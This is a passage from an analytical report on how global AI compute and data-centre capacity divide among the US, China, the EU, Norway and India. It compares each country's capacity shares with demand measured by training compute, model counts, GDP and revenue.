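The 14.1% in known clusters looks like a larger disagreement, but most of it comes from the unit. In H100-equivalents, Pilz and colleagues found 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU. Suppose clusters elsewhere stand in the same proportion to the American total as they do in 16-bit operations, 6.7 to 74.5. They would then have about 76,000, and China's share would be

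110,000 ÷ (850,000 + 110,000 + 50,000 + 76,000) = 10%.

The match with the customs estimate is partly luck, because the cluster data miss nearly all of Google's TPUs and about 98% of the chips Nvidia designed for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds. That is sensible for the amount of compute in China, but China's true share could be below 14.1%, because the data also miss so many American chips.

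China's share rises from about 10% to 21% or 22% when the measure includes ordinary computing. In the data from Everlyn and colleagues, China has 24 of the world's 111 GW of data-centre power and the United States has 56. The American share is therefore a little over twice China's, as it is in Wu's figures, compared with five times in known clusters, seven times in the customs data and about fourteen times by ownership. Measures of all computing understate the American lead in AI chips because American data centres contain more AI compute for their size. The United States has 72% of AI compute and 50% of data-centre power, while China has 10% and 22%, so American data centres have about three times as much AI compute per megawatt as Chinese ones.

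Stanford HAI reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That would mean China has fewer than 543, but SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 there. Stanford HAI's count probably misses many Chinese sites, so the large US lead it shows is not good evidence of a similar lead in AI chips.

None of the AI-chip estimates for China includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If their share was 48% at the end of 2025, the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had bought legally or made were the other 52%. Chinese users then had about 2.3 million in total, of which 450,000 were abroad. This total would be 12% of the world's stock,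 compared with 9% for the chips inside China.

Even for a single buyer, it can be hard to tell smuggled chips from rented ones. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Those 50,000 chips count toward Southeast Asia's capacity or China's, depending on where they were. Even if they were all H100s, they would make up only 0.25% of the world's stock, but they outnumber the roughly 38,000 GPUs in India's public pool.

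Renting abroad will probably matter more in future. Everlyn and colleagues expect the overseas data-centre capacity leased by Chinese hyperscalers to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. The forecast excludes the hundreds of thousands of GPUs these companies rent from Western clouds.

### The EU, Europe and EMEA

The gap between 5% of AI compute and 13% of all data-centre capacity suggests that Europe's data centres, like China's, do relatively little AI work. The gap may be smaller than that, because the sources define Europe differently. The 4.8% in known clusters covers only the 27 EU members. Norway has another 1.8%, and Britain, which is not among the five largest holders, has less than 1.4%. The EU, Norway and Britain together therefore have between 6.6% and 8%. The figure to compare with Roland Berger's 13% is closer to 7 or 8% than to 5%, unless Europe 2031's estimate of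 5% for the whole continent is right.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 14 GW for EMEA is 12.6% of the world total. Roland Berger puts Europe alone at 13%, although Europe is only part of EMEA. The two firms must be using different totals, dates or definitions of capacity, so subtracting one figure from the other won't give the Gulf states' share.

Either way, Europe's share of AI compute is well below its share of data centres in general. European companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, so export controls don't explain this gap, though they partly explain China's. Roland Berger expects Europe's 13% to fall to about 10% by 2030, and blames slow grid connections, energy prices and permits. Even with that fall, Europe's capacity would rise by about 54% if the world total doubled.

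### The calculated ratios

The cluster data have gaps, but they are the best source for a comparison because they cover the United States, China and the EU by location at one date, May 2025. That date is also close to that of the mid-2025 list of the largest models, on which American developers account for 90% of training compute and Chinese developers for 7%. The EU's share is about 2.6%, from Mistral's two models.

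The table's GDP figures are rounded shares of world output in 2025. At market exchange rates, the United States had about 26%, the EU 18%, China 17% and India just under 4%. After adjustment for price differences, the United States had about 15%, the EU 14%, China 20% and India a little over 8%.

A third way to define demand is by the number of models. By September 2025, Epoch AI had recorded 320 large-scale models from the United States, 169 from China, 45 from the EU and 42 from Britain. Epoch AI puts the American share at over half, so the world total must be below 640, and the table uses an assumed total of 600.

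| Definition of demand | United States | China | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 74.5 ÷ 90 = 0.83 | 14.1 ÷ 7 = 2.0 | 4.8 ÷ 2.6 = 1.8 | undefined |
| Number of large-scale models | 74.5 ÷ 53 = 1.4 | 14.1 ÷ 28 = 0.5 | 4.8 ÷ 7.5 = 0.6 | – |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 74.5 ÷ 26 = 2.9 | 14.1 ÷ 17 = 0.8 | 4.8 ÷ 18 = 0.27 | below 0.4 |
| GDP adjusted for prices | 74.5 ÷ 15 = 5.0 | 14.1 ÷ 20 = 0.7 | 4.8 ÷ 14 = 0.34 | below 0.2 |

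The United States ranks last of the three in the first row and first in all the others. China and the EU appear to have about twice the capacity they need in the first row, but less than they need in every other row.

### Why the United States appears dependent

Some American developers use data centres abroad, but the American ratio of 0.83 is not evidence of this, because it would be low even if none did. American developers have 90% of training demand, and no country can host more than 100% of capacity, so the highest possible American ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. The ratio falls below 1 once other countries host more than 10% of capacity.

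Most of the world's AI chips are not used to train the largest models, so the United States has far more capacity than its developers need for training. By the earlier estimate, the five leading American developers used about 19% of the world's running capacity for research and training at the end of 2025. The United States hosts about 72%, nearly four times as much. Those five companies used about 38% for all their AI work, including inference. Epoch AI adds up to 5% for the computing that hyperscalers use to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, which brings the total to as much as 43%. American capacity is still 1.7 times that. Other American users also need chips, so this comparison doesn't measure coverage for the whole country, but it shows that the 0.83 figure does not indicate a shortage of capacity for training.

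Counting compute by owner could eliminate the apparent dependence. American companies own between 74% and 95% of the world's AI compute, depending on who owns the chips that Epoch AI could not assign. Dividing those shares by 90% gives ratios of 0.8 to 1.06.

### Why hosts with few developers appear self-sufficient

The EU's ratio of 1.8, by contrast, is high because only one EU developer, Mistral, has models on the list. The ratio would be undefined if Mistral had trained nothing. If it had used twice as much compute, in any country, the ratio would drop to about 0.9 and the EU would appear slightly short of capacity.

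Including Britain changes the result again. If Google's two Gemini models are split between the United States and Britain, Britain has about 2.8% of training demand. The EU, Norway and Britain together then have 5.4% of demand and 6.6 to 8% of capacity, so their ratio of capacity to demand is 1.2 to 1.5.

The EU's ratio depends on which models are counted. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models for 2025, including one from France, the only one from the EU, and one from Britain. That gives the EU about 1% of demand and a ratio of 4.6, compared with 0.6 on the longer list of large-scale models. The EU has many developers of medium-sized models but almost none of the largest, so a stricter threshold lowers its share of demand and makes it look better supplied.

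Norway shows the effect most clearly. It has 1.8% of known cluster performance and about 0.4% of world GDP, so its ratio by GDP is 4.5. It has no developer on the list of the largest models, so it has no ratio by training compute. A single Norwegian model of 10²⁵ FLOP, the smallest that qualifies, would account for 0.8% of the list's training compute and give Norway a ratio of 2.3 by that measure. Norway has plenty of capacity by either ratio, but foreign companies use much of it.

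### India

India has no model on the list either, so its ratio is undefined. Adding one model of the minimum size would make the ratio at most 1.75. A ratio of 1.75 would suggest that India has ample compute, although it hosts less than 1.4% of known cluster performance.

The other proxies for demand give much lower ratios. The table uses the general data-centre shares because no source gives a firm figure for India's AI chips.

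| India's capacity share | Demand as 20% of the world's data | Demand as 8% of GDP, adjusted for prices | Demand as 4% of GDP at market rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Sen) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3% (ICRA) | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The ratio varies fivefold with the choice of stand-in for demand and threefold with the capacity estimate. The lowest ratio, 0.05, depends on the claim that India has a fifth of the world's data, the figure with the weakest evidence in the table. India's shortage of AI chips could still be worse than the ratios of 0.25 to 0.75 suggest, because the 38,000 GPUs in its public pool would be only 0.2% of the world's stock even if all of them were H100s. Private companies have more GPUs, but no source gives the number.

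Announced projects could change India's position, though probably by less than they seem to. Epoch AI lists a one-gigawatt site that Reliance Industries plans at Jamnagar in Gujarat for 2027, and estimates from its power supply that it will hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If that capacity were added to the world's stock at the end of 2025, India would have about 5% of the total and a ratio above 1 by GDP. But if the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach about 218 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and Jamnagar will be 0.5% of it.

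### China's surplus or shortage

China's ratio changes with both shares. Combining the four capacity estimates with two definitions of demand gives a tenfold range.

| China's capacity share | Demand as 7% of training compute | Demand as 17% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (chips that Chinese companies own) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10% (chips that arrived or were made in China) | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 14.1% (known clusters) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
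| 21% (general computing) | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The last row is the least useful because it compares general computing with demand for AI. The 5% capacity figure also fits poorly because it counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones. That leaves the middle two rows, where China has a surplus by training compute and a shortage by GDP. The demand figures are uncertain too. China's share of training compute ranged from 5% to 11% under the earlier counting rules, so with capacity fixed at 10%, the ratio of capacity to demand could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.

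Revenue is another rough measure of demand. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, or about 9% of the eight companies' total. With 10% of capacity, China's ratio would be 1.1. Including other American companies would lower China's share of revenue and raise the ratio. If Chinese companies charge less for the same work, revenue understates how much compute their customers use, and the true ratio is lower.

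### Results that hold and results that reverse

The United States has the largest share of capacity in every estimate that measures computing or power, from 46% to 74.5%. It loses first place only in counts that ignore size, such as the 2023 counts of supercomputers and cloud regions, in which China came first. The United States' share of capacity also exceeds its share of GDP in every estimate. An error of five percentage points in the cluster data would not change either result.

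Europe and India each have a smaller share of computing capacity than of world GDP, even on the figures that favour them most. Roland Berger puts Europe's share of data-centre capacity at 13%, and Doan and colleagues put its share of world GDP at 16%, which gives a ratio of 0.8. India's highest ratio is also about 0.8. Adding five percentage points to the EU's 4.8% share of AI chips would raise its ratio to GDP share only from 0.27 to 0.54.

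Claims about whether a country has enough capacity for training are much weaker, because the answer depends on the measure. The United States has too little capacity if demand is measured by training compute and more than enough if it is measured by GDP, while the reverse is true for the EU. China appears to have a surplus when demand is measured by training compute and capacity is counted by location, but the surplus disappears if either demand is measured by GDP or capacity is counted by owner. India's training ratio cannot be calculated until one of its developers produces a large enough model.
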